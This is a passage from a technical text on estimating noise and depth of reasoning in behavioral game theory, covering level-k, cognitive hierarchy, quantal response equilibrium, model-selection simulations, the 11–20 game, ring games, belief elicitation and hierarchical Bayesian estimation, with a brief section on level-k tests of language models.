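In an earlier analysis of nine of the datasets, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Behavioral Game Theoretic Models*, also found that the pooled data determined the coefficients of quantal level-k sharply, but the values were very different from the later ones. Level 1 had a β of 3.1 and level 2 a β of 0.18, so the supposedly shallower thinkers were 17 times as precise, whereas in the later analysis level 2 was more than three times as precise as level 1. When one option is worth one cent more than the other, a level-1 player picks it 96 per cent of the time according to the earlier estimate and 54 per cent according to the later one. Level-2 players also outnumbered level-1 players in the earlier analysis but were the smaller group in the later one.

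The earlier analysis drew 400 choices from each dataset. The later one used every choice, which gave the largest experiments more weight, and added a tenth dataset. These differences may explain the reversal. But if quantal level-k were true and its parameters were the same in every experiment, a different mix of data should not have moved precise estimates this far.

To check their later method, Wright and Leyton-Brown ran a parameter-recovery study on 100 sets of choices simulated from quantal level-k. For every parameter, the 95 per cent interval contained the true value in at least 93 of the 100 sets. So the pooled games can identify the parameters of quantal level-k when the players follow that model. The narrow intervals for real players depend on those players following it too, and the contradictory estimates are a reason to doubt that they do. The one result that recurs is the low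 β that level 2 attributes to level 1, which the earlier analysis put between 0.023 and 0.034.

Some parameters stay poorly determined even in the pooled data. In the level-k model with uniform errors, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated the share of level-0 players at 18 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 to 42. The interval is wide because level-0 players and errors by level-1 players can produce the same choices. If 30 per cent of players in a three-action game are at level 0 and the rest are perfect level-1 players, the level-1 action gets 80 per cent of the choices, 70 from the level-1 players and 10 from level-0 players who pick it by chance. The other two actions get 10 per cent each. The frequencies are the same if everybody is at level 1 and errs 20 per cent of the time. This is true of any game with three actions, and 108 of the 142 games have three actions per player.

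Following the same people across games would help separate noise from depth, since a level-0 player chooses at random every time while a level-1 player errs only occasionally. Wright and Leyton-Brown used a likelihood that treats every choice as a separate draw from the population, which discards this information.

### Simulated players whose model is known

Nobody knows which model correctly describes a real player, so it is hard to say how often an analysis picks the wrong one. Healy and Park (2022), in *Model Selection Accuracy in Behavioral Game Theory*, therefore simulated 3,000 players from each of seven models, with parameters that varied from player to player. Every player made one choice in each of twelve games with three actions. They then fitted all seven models to each player's twelve choices and checked whether the model that had generated the player came out best.

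Four of the models were versions of level-k and cognitive hierarchy, two of each. In these models, a player takes the best response with probability 1 − ε and otherwise trembles, choosing by the logit rule. One version of each allows trembles to any action, and the other allows them only to worse actions than the best response. The remaining three models were quantal level-k, QRE, and hierarchical quantal response. In hierarchical quantal response, all levels share one β and know how noisy the level below is.

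A model with more parameters fits the data more easily, so researchers don't simply pick the model with the highest likelihood. Healy and Park compared four ways of correcting for this. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits a model to eleven games, predicts the twelfth, and repeats this for every game. Two-fold cross-validation fits the model to six games and predicts the other six. The Bayesian and Akaike information criteria (BIC and AIC) score the model's fit to all twelve games and subtract a penalty for each parameter.

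On average, the true model won for 25 to 45 per cent of players, with the lowest rate under leave-one-out and the highest under AIC. A random guess would be right one time in seven. The averages include a share of every tie. Outright wins alone average 13 per cent under leave-one-out, 15 per cent under two-fold cross-validation, 42 per cent under BIC and 43 per cent under AIC. The rates also differ widely between models.

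| True model | Wins outright, leave-one-out | Ties for first, leave-one-out | Wins outright, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k, trembles on any action | 1% | 93% | 1% |
| Level-k, trembles on worse actions | 45% | 23% | 58% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, trembles on any action | 4% | 71% | 12% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, trembles on worse actions | 15% | 21% | 31% |
| Quantal level-k | 2% | 85% | 5% |
| Hierarchical quantal response | 2% | 85% | 93% |
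| QRE | 19% | 0% | 94% |

The ties come from players who make no visible errors. Suppose a level-2 player chooses the level-2 best response in all twelve games. All six models can give his choices a probability of 1. The level-k models do so with ε = 0, the quantal models with a high enough β, and the cognitive hierarchy models with a high enough average number of steps. His level is fairly clear, but his choices provide almost no evidence about how he would err.

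BIC and AIC break such ties in favour of the model with the fewest parameters. Among the six models with levels, hierarchical quantal response has the fewest, with two. Its success rate of 93 per cent overstates how well BIC can distinguish it from the others, because BIC also chose it for 95 per cent of the players who really followed level-k with trembles on any action and for 89 per cent of those who followed quantal level-k.

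Healy and Park tried to reduce the ties by dividing all payoffs by 100. Under the logit rule this is the same as dividing β by 100, so players make more errors, which should help separate the models because they differ mainly in their errors. Healy and Park also added much higher values of β, so some players remained almost perfect. Under leave-one-out, ties fell from 85 to 28 per cent for quantal level-k and from 93 to 56 per cent for level-k with trembles on any action. But the true model's average share of outright wins rose only from 13 to 14 per cent under leave-one-out, and fell from 42 to 31 per cent under BIC. Many players who had fitted several models perfectly now chose so erratically that a wrong model could fit them better than the true one.

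Real players probably produce fewer perfect ties than these simulated ones, because their choices appear to be noisier. Healy and Park drew β from 33 values, 26 of which were above 2 per point in the original payoffs. Wright and Leyton-Brown's later estimates for real players correspond to only about 0.3 and 1.1 per point, since a point was worth about 2 cents in the Stahl and Wilson experiment from which Healy and Park adapted the games.

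### Mistaking equilibrium players for level-k players

Comparing two models at a time avoids most ties. Healy and Park compared each model with levels against QRE, using players from both models. The table shows how often the true model won.

| Model compared with QRE | It is true and wins, leave-one-out | QRE is true and wins, leave-one-out | It is true and wins, BIC | QRE is true and wins, BIC |
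|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k, trembles on any action | 95% | 24% | 98% | 99% |
| Level-k, trembles on worse actions | 76% | 49% | 93% | 98% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, trembles on any action | 78% | 96% | 92% | 98% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, trembles on worse actions | 46% | 97% | 77% | 98% |
| Quantal level-k | 89% | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Hierarchical quantal response | 90% | 93% | 94% | 97% |

In the first row, leave-one-out cross-validation misclassifies about 5 per cent of level-k players as QRE players, but 76 per cent of QRE players as level-k players. A researcher who used it on a population of only QRE players would conclude that most of them reason in levels.

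The level-k models in this contest include a type that plays the Nash equilibrium, and most of the mistakes involve that type. In six of the twelve games each player has one equilibrium action, and a QRE player with even a moderate β nearly always takes it. In the other six the equilibrium is a mixture. One of these has equilibrium probabilities of 53, 17 and 30 per cent, and a QRE player will sometimes take the 17 per cent action. A lower β gives that action a higher probability, so observing it lowers the estimate of β. QRE uses the same β for all the games, so it then gives the equilibrium actions in the first six games too low a probability. The level-k model predicts those games better because its Nash type can be free of noise.

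This directly affects estimates of the rationality coefficient, β. The estimate was 1 or lower for 86 per cent of the QRE players, although Healy and Park drew β from a set of mostly higher values. At a mixed equilibrium, all three actions have the same expected payoff, so even a very reliable player's choices look random there.

Trembles on any action give level-k a further advantage. Since all actions have the same expected payoff at a mixed equilibrium, a tremble picks each of them a third of the time. With ε = 0.1, this raises the probability of the 17 per cent action to 18.6 per cent, so the model's fit suffers less when a player takes it.

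Most errors in the other direction come from zero likelihoods. Suppose a player follows some level's best responses in eleven games and trembles in the twelfth. When the twelfth game is left out, the model estimates ε = 0 from the rest and gives her actual choice zero probability, so it cannot win however well it predicts the other games. Cognitive hierarchy with trembles on worse actions is especially prone to this because its extra parameter lets it match more patterns of play perfectly. It lost to QRE for 1,605 of the 3,000 players who followed it, and 84 per cent of those losses involved a likelihood of zero or very nearly zero.

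BIC never leaves a game out, so it avoids zero likelihoods, and it picked the right model more often in every pair. But its penalty depends only on the number of parameters and the number of choices, while how easily a model overfits also depends on the games. In guessing games with hundreds of possible numbers, BIC identified quantal level-k players in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent for leave-one-out.

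Healy and Park generated 1,000 random games and picked the twelve in which the predictions of two models differed most, but these better games helped only partly. Under leave-one-out, QRE's success rate against level-k with trembles on any action rose from 24 to 52 per cent, still no better than chance. Playing more games always helped under BIC, but under leave-one-out QRE did worse against level-k as the number of games rose from four to twelve, because a zero likelihood ruled out level-k more often when there were only four games.

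Healy and Park recommend that researchers simulate players in their own games before they compare models on real data. Wright and Leyton-Brown used simulated data to check their parameter estimates for quantal level-k, but not their choice between models. Zero likelihoods and perfect ties are less likely in their comparison, because they fitted each model to thousands of choices by many people, and such a pool always contains some errors. But the pooled estimates describe a population, so researchers cannot tell from them whether a particular player is a careful level-1 thinker or a careless level-2 thinker.

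## What data can separate levels of reasoning

Researchers can tell a careful level-1 thinker from a careless level-2 thinker only if noise and depth of reasoning affect the data differently. They can design games in which players at each level choose differently. They can also collect data other than choices, such as what players say they expect others to do, what they write to their teammates, and which facts they look up before deciding.

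### The 11–20 game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) presents a game in which each level of reasoning corresponds to a different number. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives the amount they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives another 20 shekels.

- Level 0 requests 20, the largest amount on offer.
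- Level 1 expects 20 and requests 19, which pays 39.
- Level 2 expects 19 and requests 18, which pays 38.
- Level 3 expects 18 and requests 17, which pays 37.

The chain continues down to 11 at level 9. Each step only requires subtracting one, so few errors should come from arithmetic.

The predictions hold for a range of beliefs. If level-0 players choose at random, every number from 11 to 19 has a one-in-ten chance of the bonus, which adds 2 shekels on average. Requesting 19 therefore pays 21 on average, more than any other number. Level-2 players can also be unsure whether others will request 19. If a share p of the others request 19 and the rest request 20, then 18 pays 18 + 20p on average and 19 pays 19 + 20(1 − p), so 18 is better whenever p is above 52.5 per cent. In Nagel's guessing game, by contrast, even a small doubt about the others changes the best guess.

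Students in Tel Aviv played the basic game and two variants. In the cycle version, a player who requests 20 also wins the bonus if the other requests 11. In the costless version, a player who requests 20 receives 20, and a player who requests any other number receives 17 plus any bonus, so a player gives up nothing by requesting 18 instead of 19.

| Share choosing | 11 to 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
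|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, basic version | 50% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Basic version, 108 students | 20% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| Cycle version, 72 students | 8% | 10% | 22% | 47% | 13% |
| Costless version, 53 students | 15% | 9% | 21% | 40% | 15% |

For the basic version, Arad and Rubinstein fitted a model with levels 0 to 3 and a group that chooses at random. They put 32 per cent of players in the random group. Of the rest, 43 per cent were at level 3, 39 per cent at level 2, 13 per cent at level 1 and 5 per cent at level 0.

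These choices separate one level from another only if we assume that players reason in levels. In a logit QRE with β = 0.4 per shekel, where everyone has correct beliefs and nobody has a level, 66 per cent of players choose 17, 18 or 19, compared with 74 per cent of the students. Requesting 17 was also the best response to the students' choices, paying 23 shekels on average, compared with about 20 for requesting 19. A player who predicted the others accurately would therefore look like a level-3 thinker. In the cognitive hierarchy model, level 3 and every higher level choose 17.

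The students' own explanations are better evidence of their levels of reasoning. After choosing, they had to explain their choice on the back of the form, which they had not expected. Almost everyone who chose 18 or 19 described the chain of undercutting, as did 77 per cent of those who chose 17. Nobody who chose a number from 11 to 15 described five or more steps, and many students who chose low numbers said they had guessed. Scoring every choice by its place in the chain would count those guesses as very deep reasoning.

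The variants show that a player's level depends on what they expect others to do as well as on how far they can reason. The cycle version made 20 slightly more attractive and roughly quadrupled the share who chose 19, even though Arad and Rubinstein had randomly assigned students from the same classes to the basic and cycle versions. The students probably expected more people to request 20. In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter found that choices moved closer to equilibrium when players had little time. Equilibrium puts more weight on low numbers, so a scale based on the chain would tend to rate hurried players as deeper thinkers. Lindner and Sutter instead attribute the change to intuition.

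### Ring games

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used games that require no assumption about what level-0 players do. The players form a ring, and each player's payoff depends on her own action and her neighbour's. In a ring of three, for example, Ann's payoff depends on Bob's action, Bob's on Cara's, and Cara's on Ann's. Cara's dominant action is left in game 1 and right in game 2, and only her payoffs differ between the two games.

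Suppose going left gives Bob 16 if Cara goes left and 4 if she goes right, while going right gives him 0 and 8 respectively. If he knows Cara will take her dominant action, he should go left in game 1 and right in game 2. If he does not think about Cara's payoffs and treats both her actions as equally likely, left gives him 10 on average and right gives him 4, so he goes left in both games. Ann's payoffs work the same way, but she has to predict Bob, which requires thinking about what he expects Cara to do.

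A participant plays all three positions in both games, and the positions in which she changes her action show her order of rationality.

| Order of rationality | As Cara | As Bob | As Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: rational | changes | same | same |
| 2: also believes that others are rational | changes | changes | same |
| 3: also believes that others believe this | changes | changes | changes |

The table relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that people do not respond to payoffs too far round the ring for them to think about. A person at order 1 may hold any belief about Cara, as long as it is the same in both games. Kneeland describes this restriction as considerably weaker than the assumptions behind other designs.

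The restriction also helps with choice noise. At order 1, Bob sees a gap of 6 in favour of left in both games, so he goes left equally often in both, whatever his β and the shape of his errors. If he goes left more often in game 1, noise cannot be the reason. A single choice in each game is much weaker evidence than these frequencies. With β = 0.2, Bob at order 1 goes left 77 per cent of the time, so 18 per cent of the time he will go left in game 1 and right in game 2 by chance, and look like someone at order 2.

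Kneeland used rings of four players, which add one more order. She estimated that 93 per cent of participants were rational, 71 per cent also believed that others were rational, 44 per cent held second-order beliefs, and 22 per cent held at least third-order beliefs. By subtraction, 22 per cent stopped at order 1, 27 per cent at order 2 and 22 per cent at order 3. A participant at order 1 may be unable to reason further, or she may doubt that the others are rational, and we cannot tell which from her choices.

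The structure of a game can also distort the order that researchers infer from it, enough to make the result invalid, according to Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021). They derived a new class of games, e-ring games, from a set of axioms and compared the same people's classifications in these games and in standard ones.

### Level tests for language models

Researchers also use games to measure how deeply language models reason about others. Well-known games are poor tests because the models have probably read about them and may recall the usual answer. Another problem, which Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, is that players at different levels of reasoning choose the same action in some of these games.

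In one example, two players negotiate over a pool of items. Each claims a bundle, and both get nothing if the claims overlap. Suppose the pool holds three books and two hats, and level 0 claims two books and one hat. The best response is to claim everything that is left, so level 1 claims one book and one hat. Level 2 responds to level 1 by claiming the other two books and one hat, which is the same claim level 0 made. Higher levels keep alternating between these two claims, so a player's claim shows only whether their level is odd or even.

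Zhang and Sarkar call a game level-K distinguishable if no two levels from 0 to K choose the same action. No game with finitely many actions can meet this condition for every K, because the chain of best responses must eventually repeat an action. In their Ring 11–20 game, five players sit in a circle and each requests a number from 1 to 20. A player gains 10 for requesting exactly 3 less than the left neighbour and 3 for requesting exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. Starting from 20, the levels request

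20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13,

and level 10 returns to 20. A model that merely subtracts 3 at every step goes wrong at level 4.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro were tested on this game and three adapted games, with opponents at levels 0 to 9. In one condition, the models read a description of the opponent's level. In the other, they saw 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the level. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models.

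| Game | Opponent's level described | 30 past moves shown |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game, in which two players claim parts of a sum | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

When Zhang and Sarkar described the level, Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest accuracy in every game, but at least 91 per cent of its answers were within one level of the correct one. It usually worked out a single best response correctly, but beyond level 4 it tended to stop one step too early.

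The past moves in the table came from opponents who chose by the logit rule with β = 10 and payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell when Zhang and Sarkar used β = 1 or β = 3 instead. At β = 1, an opponent's best move is at most 2.7 times as likely as the worst, so 30 moves provide little evidence of the opponent's level of reasoning.

Even a game that can separate levels of reasoning can mislead if the player makes a large mistake at the last step. Against the deepest opponents at β = 10, the models usually identified the opponent's move correctly in their written reasoning. In 64 of 80 trials they then chose the level-0 action, such as requesting 70 in the modified 11–20 game when the best response was 50. Someone who saw only the action would conclude that these models had not reasoned about the opponent.

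In the condition with described levels, the test measures whether a model can carry out a given number of steps. It doesn't show how many steps the model would take if it were given no information about its opponent.

### Asking players what they expect

In the earlier examples with actions A and B, a player's choices depended on β and on b, the probability she assigned to her opponent playing L. If she tells us b, we can work out the payoff gap she sees and then infer β from her choices. With b = 0.8, the gap in game 1 is 7, so if she chooses A 73 per cent of the time, β is about 0.14.

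Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, used stated beliefs to classify 394 students who played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, a player who defected while the other cooperated earned 50, and the other earned 12. If both defected, each earned 25. If both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48, depending on the student's group. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another one.

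A student played 25 of these repeated games, or supergames, with changing partners. At the start of each, she chose one of ten strategies to use throughout. These included Always Defect, Always Cooperate and Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In the first and last supergames, she also stated how likely she thought others were to choose each strategy, and earned more for an accurate answer.

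When the payoff from mutual cooperation is 32, Always Defect is the best response for both level 1 players, who expect a uniform mixture of the ten strategies, and level 2 players, who expect Always Defect. One student chose it and put a 100 per cent probability on others doing the same, so Gill and Rosokha classified her as level 2. Another also chose it but expected half the others to defect always and half to play a version of Tit-for-Tat that punishes for longer. Her beliefs fit neither level. Only their beliefs distinguished the two students.

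Few people state exactly uniform beliefs or choose an exact best response, so the classification has to allow for errors. Gill and Rosokha measure an error as the share of payoff a person loses by making it, and set a tolerance, η, for that share.

- A level-1 player's stated beliefs are within η of uniform, and her strategy is within η of a best response to those beliefs.
- A level-2 player's stated beliefs are within η of some mixture of strategies that level 1 might use, and her strategy is within η of a best response to those beliefs. The strategies that level 1 might use are those within η of a best response to uniform play.

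At η = 0, hardly anybody qualifies for either level. As η rises, more people qualify, but the list of strategies that a level 1 player might use also grows. Once that list contains all ten strategies, every belief fits level 2, including the uniform belief that defines level 1. The levels then overlap so much that we can learn little about anyone from the model.

Gill and Rosokha chose the tolerance η at which the largest share of students fitted exactly one level, which was 0.113 in the first supergame and 0.118 in the last. This is fairly generous. With the standard quadratic scoring rule and η at 0.113, a student who puts 43 per cent on Always Defect and spreads the rest evenly still counts as having level-1 beliefs.

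| Supergame | Level 1 only | Level 2 only | Both levels | Neither level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.7% | 20.1% | 34.5% | 30.7% |
| Last | 7.6% | 32.7% | 25.6% | 34.1% |

The shares are hard to interpret because some students fit both levels. Gill and Rosokha also assigned each of these students to a single level by lowering η until the student's beliefs fitted only one. In the first supergame, this put 41.6 per cent of all students at level 1 and 27.7 per cent at level 2, reversing the order in the original classification. In the last supergame, the shares were 28.9 and 37.1 per cent. Both classifications show a shift towards level 2 with experience and a link between level and cognitive ability, measured by a test of visual patterns. Among students who fit only one level in the original classification, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the test were 9 percentage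 points more likely to be at level 2.

This method does not depend on β for students who fit only one level. Each student's strategy falls short of the best response to her own stated beliefs by the same amount, whichever level we consider. Under the logit rule, the probability of her strategy is therefore the same for every level and cancels from the comparison, so only her beliefs determine how she is classified. Gill and Rosokha show that maximum likelihood would classify these students the same way at any β, if errors in beliefs and errors in choices are independent.

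The method instead has to assume that people act on the beliefs they state. In the first supergame, students stated their beliefs after choosing a strategy, so some may have stated beliefs that made their choice look sensible. Level 2 may also have grown because students learned what others do, without reasoning any further, since they had played against 24 opponents by the last supergame. Beliefs also cannot separate levels that expect the same thing. For example, when mutual cooperation pays 32, error-free players at level 2 and every higher level all expect their opponents to play Always Defect.

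### Messages and information search

Players' messages can show how they reach their beliefs. Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski introduced a method for collecting such messages in 2014. Two people form a team, and each sends the other a suggested choice with a message arguing for it. Both then make a final choice, and the computer picks one of the two at random. The message is a player's only way to influence her partner, so she has a reason to explain her thinking.

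Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used this method with 72 participants in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*. Research assistants first read only the messages and recorded the lowest level that each could express, along with any assumption about level-0 players. They then also saw the suggested choices and recorded the highest level that fitted. In the guessing game with a target of two thirds, the lowest and highest levels were the same for 28 participants. Another 16 could have been at level 1 or level 2.

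The messages are more informative about level-0 behaviour, which other methods usually have to assume. In the guessing game, players who mentioned a starting point expected level-0 players to average 58, fairly close to the usual assumption of 50. The 11 people whose messages showed no strategic reasoning suggested 50 on average, which was not significantly different from what the other players expected.

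The Extreme version of the 11–20 game, designed by Jacob Goeree, Philippe Louis and Jingjing Zhang, gave a different result. It places the numbers in a row of boxes in the order 19, 18, 17 and so on down to 11, followed by 20. A player wins the bonus by choosing the box just to the left of the other player's. If level 0 chooses 20, level 1 chooses 11, level 2 chooses 12, and so on up to level 9, which chooses 19. People mostly choose 19 or 20, although very few of them can be reasoning nine steps ahead.

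Wang and colleagues found that only 39 per cent of the people they classified as level 0 suggested 20, although 70 per cent of the weight in the other players' messages was on 20. The best response to the numbers that level-0 players actually suggested is 19. No number lies to the left of 19, so the best response to 19 is 20. With this assumption about level 0, the popular choices of 19 and 20 belong to levels 1 and 2, and the estimated level of someone who chooses 19 drops from 9 to 1. Many players may not have been reasoning in levels, since 34 of the 47 who suggested 19 or 20 mentioned a safe payoff.

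The information players look up gives evidence of their reasoning without anyone asking them to explain it. *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) describes experiments that Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford published in 2006. Each of two players has a target and a range of allowed guesses, and earns more the closer her guess is to her target multiplied by the other player's guess. The computer records which ranges and targets a player looks up.

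Suppose a player may guess from 100 to 500 with a target of 0.7, and her opponent may guess from 300 to 900 with a target of 1.3. At level 1, she expects the opponent to guess 600 on average, so she guesses 0.7 × 600 = 420. At level 2, she expects the opponent to take the middle of her own range, 300, and guess 1.3 × 300 = 390, so she guesses 0.7 × 390 = 273. Only the level-2 calculation requires the opponent's target, so a player who guesses 420 without looking it up is probably at level 1. A player who looks it up may be at level 2 or just curious, so researchers have to interpret search data together with the guesses. In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiments, a fairly large share of players guessed exactly the number that one of the levels predicts, which is unlikely by chance in a game with hundreds of possible guesses.

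### Whether a person's level is stable across games

A level estimated in one game helps predict a person's behaviour in another only if the level carries over. Georganas and colleagues had the same people play four undercutting games, presented as payoff tables, and six guessing games of the kind that Costa-Gomes and Crawford used. Levels were moderately stable across the undercutting games but not at all stable across the guessing games. People with higher levels in one family of games did not tend to have higher levels in the other. Quizzes that measured strategic reasoning and general intelligence mostly failed to predict levels too.

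Noise in the estimates could explain part of this result. If noise makes up half the variation in estimated levels in each of two games, the estimates will have a correlation of only 0.5 even if each person's true level is the same in both. But noise would have to make up nearly all the variation to bring the correlation close to zero.

Another result suggests that many people in the guessing games did not reason in levels. Georganas and colleagues changed the payoffs in one of these games so that players had dominant strategies. Behaviour hardly changed, and very few people chose a dominant strategy. A player at level 1 or above should have switched to one, and so should a player who chooses by the logit rule with a reasonably high β.

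Georganas and colleagues suggest that people have several rules of thumb and that the game determines which one they use. Their participants followed the exact predictions of a level much less often than Costa-Gomes and Crawford's participants, who had received longer instructions and had to calculate best responses in a test beforehand. That training may have led people to reason in levels when they otherwise would not have.

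Wang and colleagues propose that people's levels are more stable across games than they appear when measured from choices, because the usual scoring assumes the wrong level 0. They compared 72 people's levels in the two-thirds guessing game and the Extreme 11–20 game. When they measured levels from choices, the correlation between levels in the two games was −0.02. When they used messages, it was 0.26 for the lowest level consistent with each message (p = 0.096) and 0.27 for the highest (p = 0.055).

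This is weak evidence for stability. Neither correlation is significant at the 5 per cent level, and the p-values imply samples of about 40 to 50 people, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.5. The comparison with choices is also uneven, because the message figures include only people whom the assistants could place in both games. Different assistants read the messages for each game, so a single generous reader could not have produced the correlation, but the assistants may have assigned higher levels in both games to people who write clearly.

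Some of the instability probably comes from people's beliefs about their opponents. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wei James Chen, Meng-Jhang Fong and Po-Hsuan Lin, in which levels were more stable across games when people played against computers whose level they knew. In games against people, a player who can reason three steps may take one step in one game and three in another because she expects her opponents to reason to different depths.

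A model can predict how a population will play even if each person's level of reasoning changes from game to game. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, gave the language model GPT-4o instructions that describe different depths of reasoning and chose the mixture of instructions that best matched Arad and Rubinstein's data. They used this mixture to predict how 4,500 people would play 1,500 new games. In the average game, it gave people's actual choices 1.48 times as much probability as the cognitive hierarchy model did, and 1.54 times as much as GPT-4o did without the instructions. The instructions chosen using the old data therefore helped predict play in the new games. But GPT-4o also learned a great deal about human behaviour in training, so the result does not show that the 4,500 people reasoned in levels.

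## How the coefficient is estimated in practice

The researcher estimates β from people's choices in a well-chosen set of games or questions. Her method depends on how many choices she has from each person, whether she knows the payoffs, and whether she needs the estimate while the person is still choosing.

### Maximum likelihood

If she knows the payoffs, she can use maximum likelihood. The logit rule gives the probability of each choice, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to

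log-likelihood = sum over all choices of [β × payoff of the chosen option − log(sum of exp(β × payoff) over all the options)].

A computer searches for the β that makes this sum as large as possible. The search is easy because the sum has a single peak. The slope of the sum is the person's actual earnings minus her expected earnings under the model, so the two are equal at the peak. The person who chose the better option eight times out of ten, where the better option paid 1 and the worse one nothing, earned 8. Her expected earnings under the model are also 8 when β = 1.39.

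For choices between two options, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

1 ÷ √(sum of gap² × P × (1 − P)),

where P is the fitted probability of the better option. In the example it is 0.79, so the usual 95 per cent interval runs from −0.16 to 2.94. The researcher can instead keep every β whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the peak. This gives an interval from 0.00 to 3.28, which is usually more accurate in small samples because it follows the actual shape of the likelihood.

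The formula for the standard error also helps her choose questions. Very small gaps add little information because the formula squares the gap, and very large ones because the person hardly ever errs. The most informative gap is 2.4 ÷ β, at which the person errs about 8 per cent of the time. Even if every question has that gap, she needs about 230 choices to reduce the standard error to a tenth of β.

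If the person takes the better option all ten times, the log-likelihood is −10 × log(1 + exp(−β)). It is −0.49 at β = 3 and −0.07 at β = 5, and it keeps rising towards zero, so no finite β maximises it. The program stops at some large number that depends on its settings. If it stops at 15, it will report a standard error of about 570. It is better to report a lower limit of 1.05 than an estimate of 15, because a person with β below 1.05 would have less than a 5 per cent chance of taking the better option ten times in a row.

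When a model has more than one parameter, the likelihood may be flat in some direction. Very large standard errors, or a correlation close to 1 or −1 between two estimates, suggest this. But standard errors depend only on the curvature at the peak. To examine the likelihood away from the peak, the researcher can compute a profile likelihood by fixing one parameter at a series of values and re-estimating the others each time.

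Suppose a person is offered the gamble from the earlier discussion of risk aversion, which has a 10 per cent chance of paying 60 dollars and otherwise pays 1 dollar. She chooses it over a sure 5 dollars 33 times out of 100, and over a sure 3 dollars 48 times out of 100.

| Risk aversion r | Best β for that r | Fall in log-likelihood from the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
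| 2 | 0.65 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 2.31 |

The best estimate of r is about 0.5, but the 95 per cent interval extends beyond 2. As r increases beyond 5, the log-likelihood falls by at most another 0.03. If the person had faced only the question about 5 dollars, the profile would be flat for every r above 0.19.

### Fitting a quantal response equilibrium

In a game, the payoffs in the formula depend on what the opponents do. To fit a QRE, the researcher has to solve for the equilibrium at each trial value of β. Everybody picks at random when β = 0, so the computer can start there and follow the equilibrium in small steps as β rises. A common shortcut is to calculate each action's expected payoff from the observed frequencies of the opponents' actions, and then estimate β as if each player faced an ordinary decision.

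Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, show that both methods give the same β when the observed frequencies are exactly a logit QRE, but can disagree completely otherwise. They re-estimated β from a matching-pennies experiment that Ochs published in 1995. The row player earns 4 if the players choose up and left, and 1 if they choose down and right. The column player earns 1 in the other two cases. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses up 50 per cent of the time and the column player chooses left 20 per cent of the time.

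| Rounds | Share choosing up | Share choosing left | β, solving for the equilibrium | β, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | infinite | 0 |

In the last four rounds, the row player averaged 1.14 from up and 0.72 from down, while the column player averaged 0.55 from left and 0.46 from right. Both players chose their better action less than half the time, so the shortcut puts β at its lowest possible value. The full method finds the QRE that best fits the observed frequencies. In this case that is the Nash equilibrium, so the estimate is infinite, but this doesn't mean that the players made no mistakes. When the two estimates differ this much, the data are not close to any QRE at which they could match, and neither estimate is a good measure of how carefully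 people chose.

In *Application: A Quantal Response Equilibrium with discrete types*, a chapter of his online textbook, Bland writes that he would not have used the shortcut in an earlier paper if he had known about this problem. Solving for the equilibrium can also be difficult, because some games have several equilibria at the same β. *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation* (Bland, 2026) proposes a simulation-based method for such games.

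### Hierarchical estimation

Experiments often collect too few choices from each person for a useful separate estimate. A hierarchical model assumes that people's coefficients come from a population distribution, for example

log βᵢ ~ Normal(μ, σ²),

where βᵢ is the coefficient of person i. The computer estimates μ and σ from everybody's choices, along with each person's own βᵢ. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the result as a compromise between individual and aggregate patterns, weighted by how precise each of them is.

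Using the population distribution of β as a prior prevents infinite estimates. Suppose the population median is 1.4 and log β has a standard deviation of σ = 0.5, so about two thirds of people have a β between 0.85 and 2.3. For the person who made ten correct choices in a row, the posterior median is 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.9 to 5.1. She is probably more reliable than average, but we can't conclude from ten choices that she never errs.

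If the population median were 5 instead, her posterior median would be 5.5. Her choices rule out low values but can't distinguish between high ones, so the estimate depends mostly on the population. Relying on the population is reasonable if she belongs to it and the researcher has estimated it well from other people, but it would be a mistake to treat the 5.5 as a measurement of her.

A prior that looks neutral does not avoid this problem. If the researcher analyses only the ten correct choices and treats every β from 0 to 100 as equally likely beforehand, the posterior median is 51. Extending the range to 1,000 raises the median to 501. In a paper that accompanies his textbook, *Structural Bayesian Techniques for Experimental and Behavioral Economics*, Bland warns about the influence of very diffuse priors.

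### A worked example with attackers and defenders

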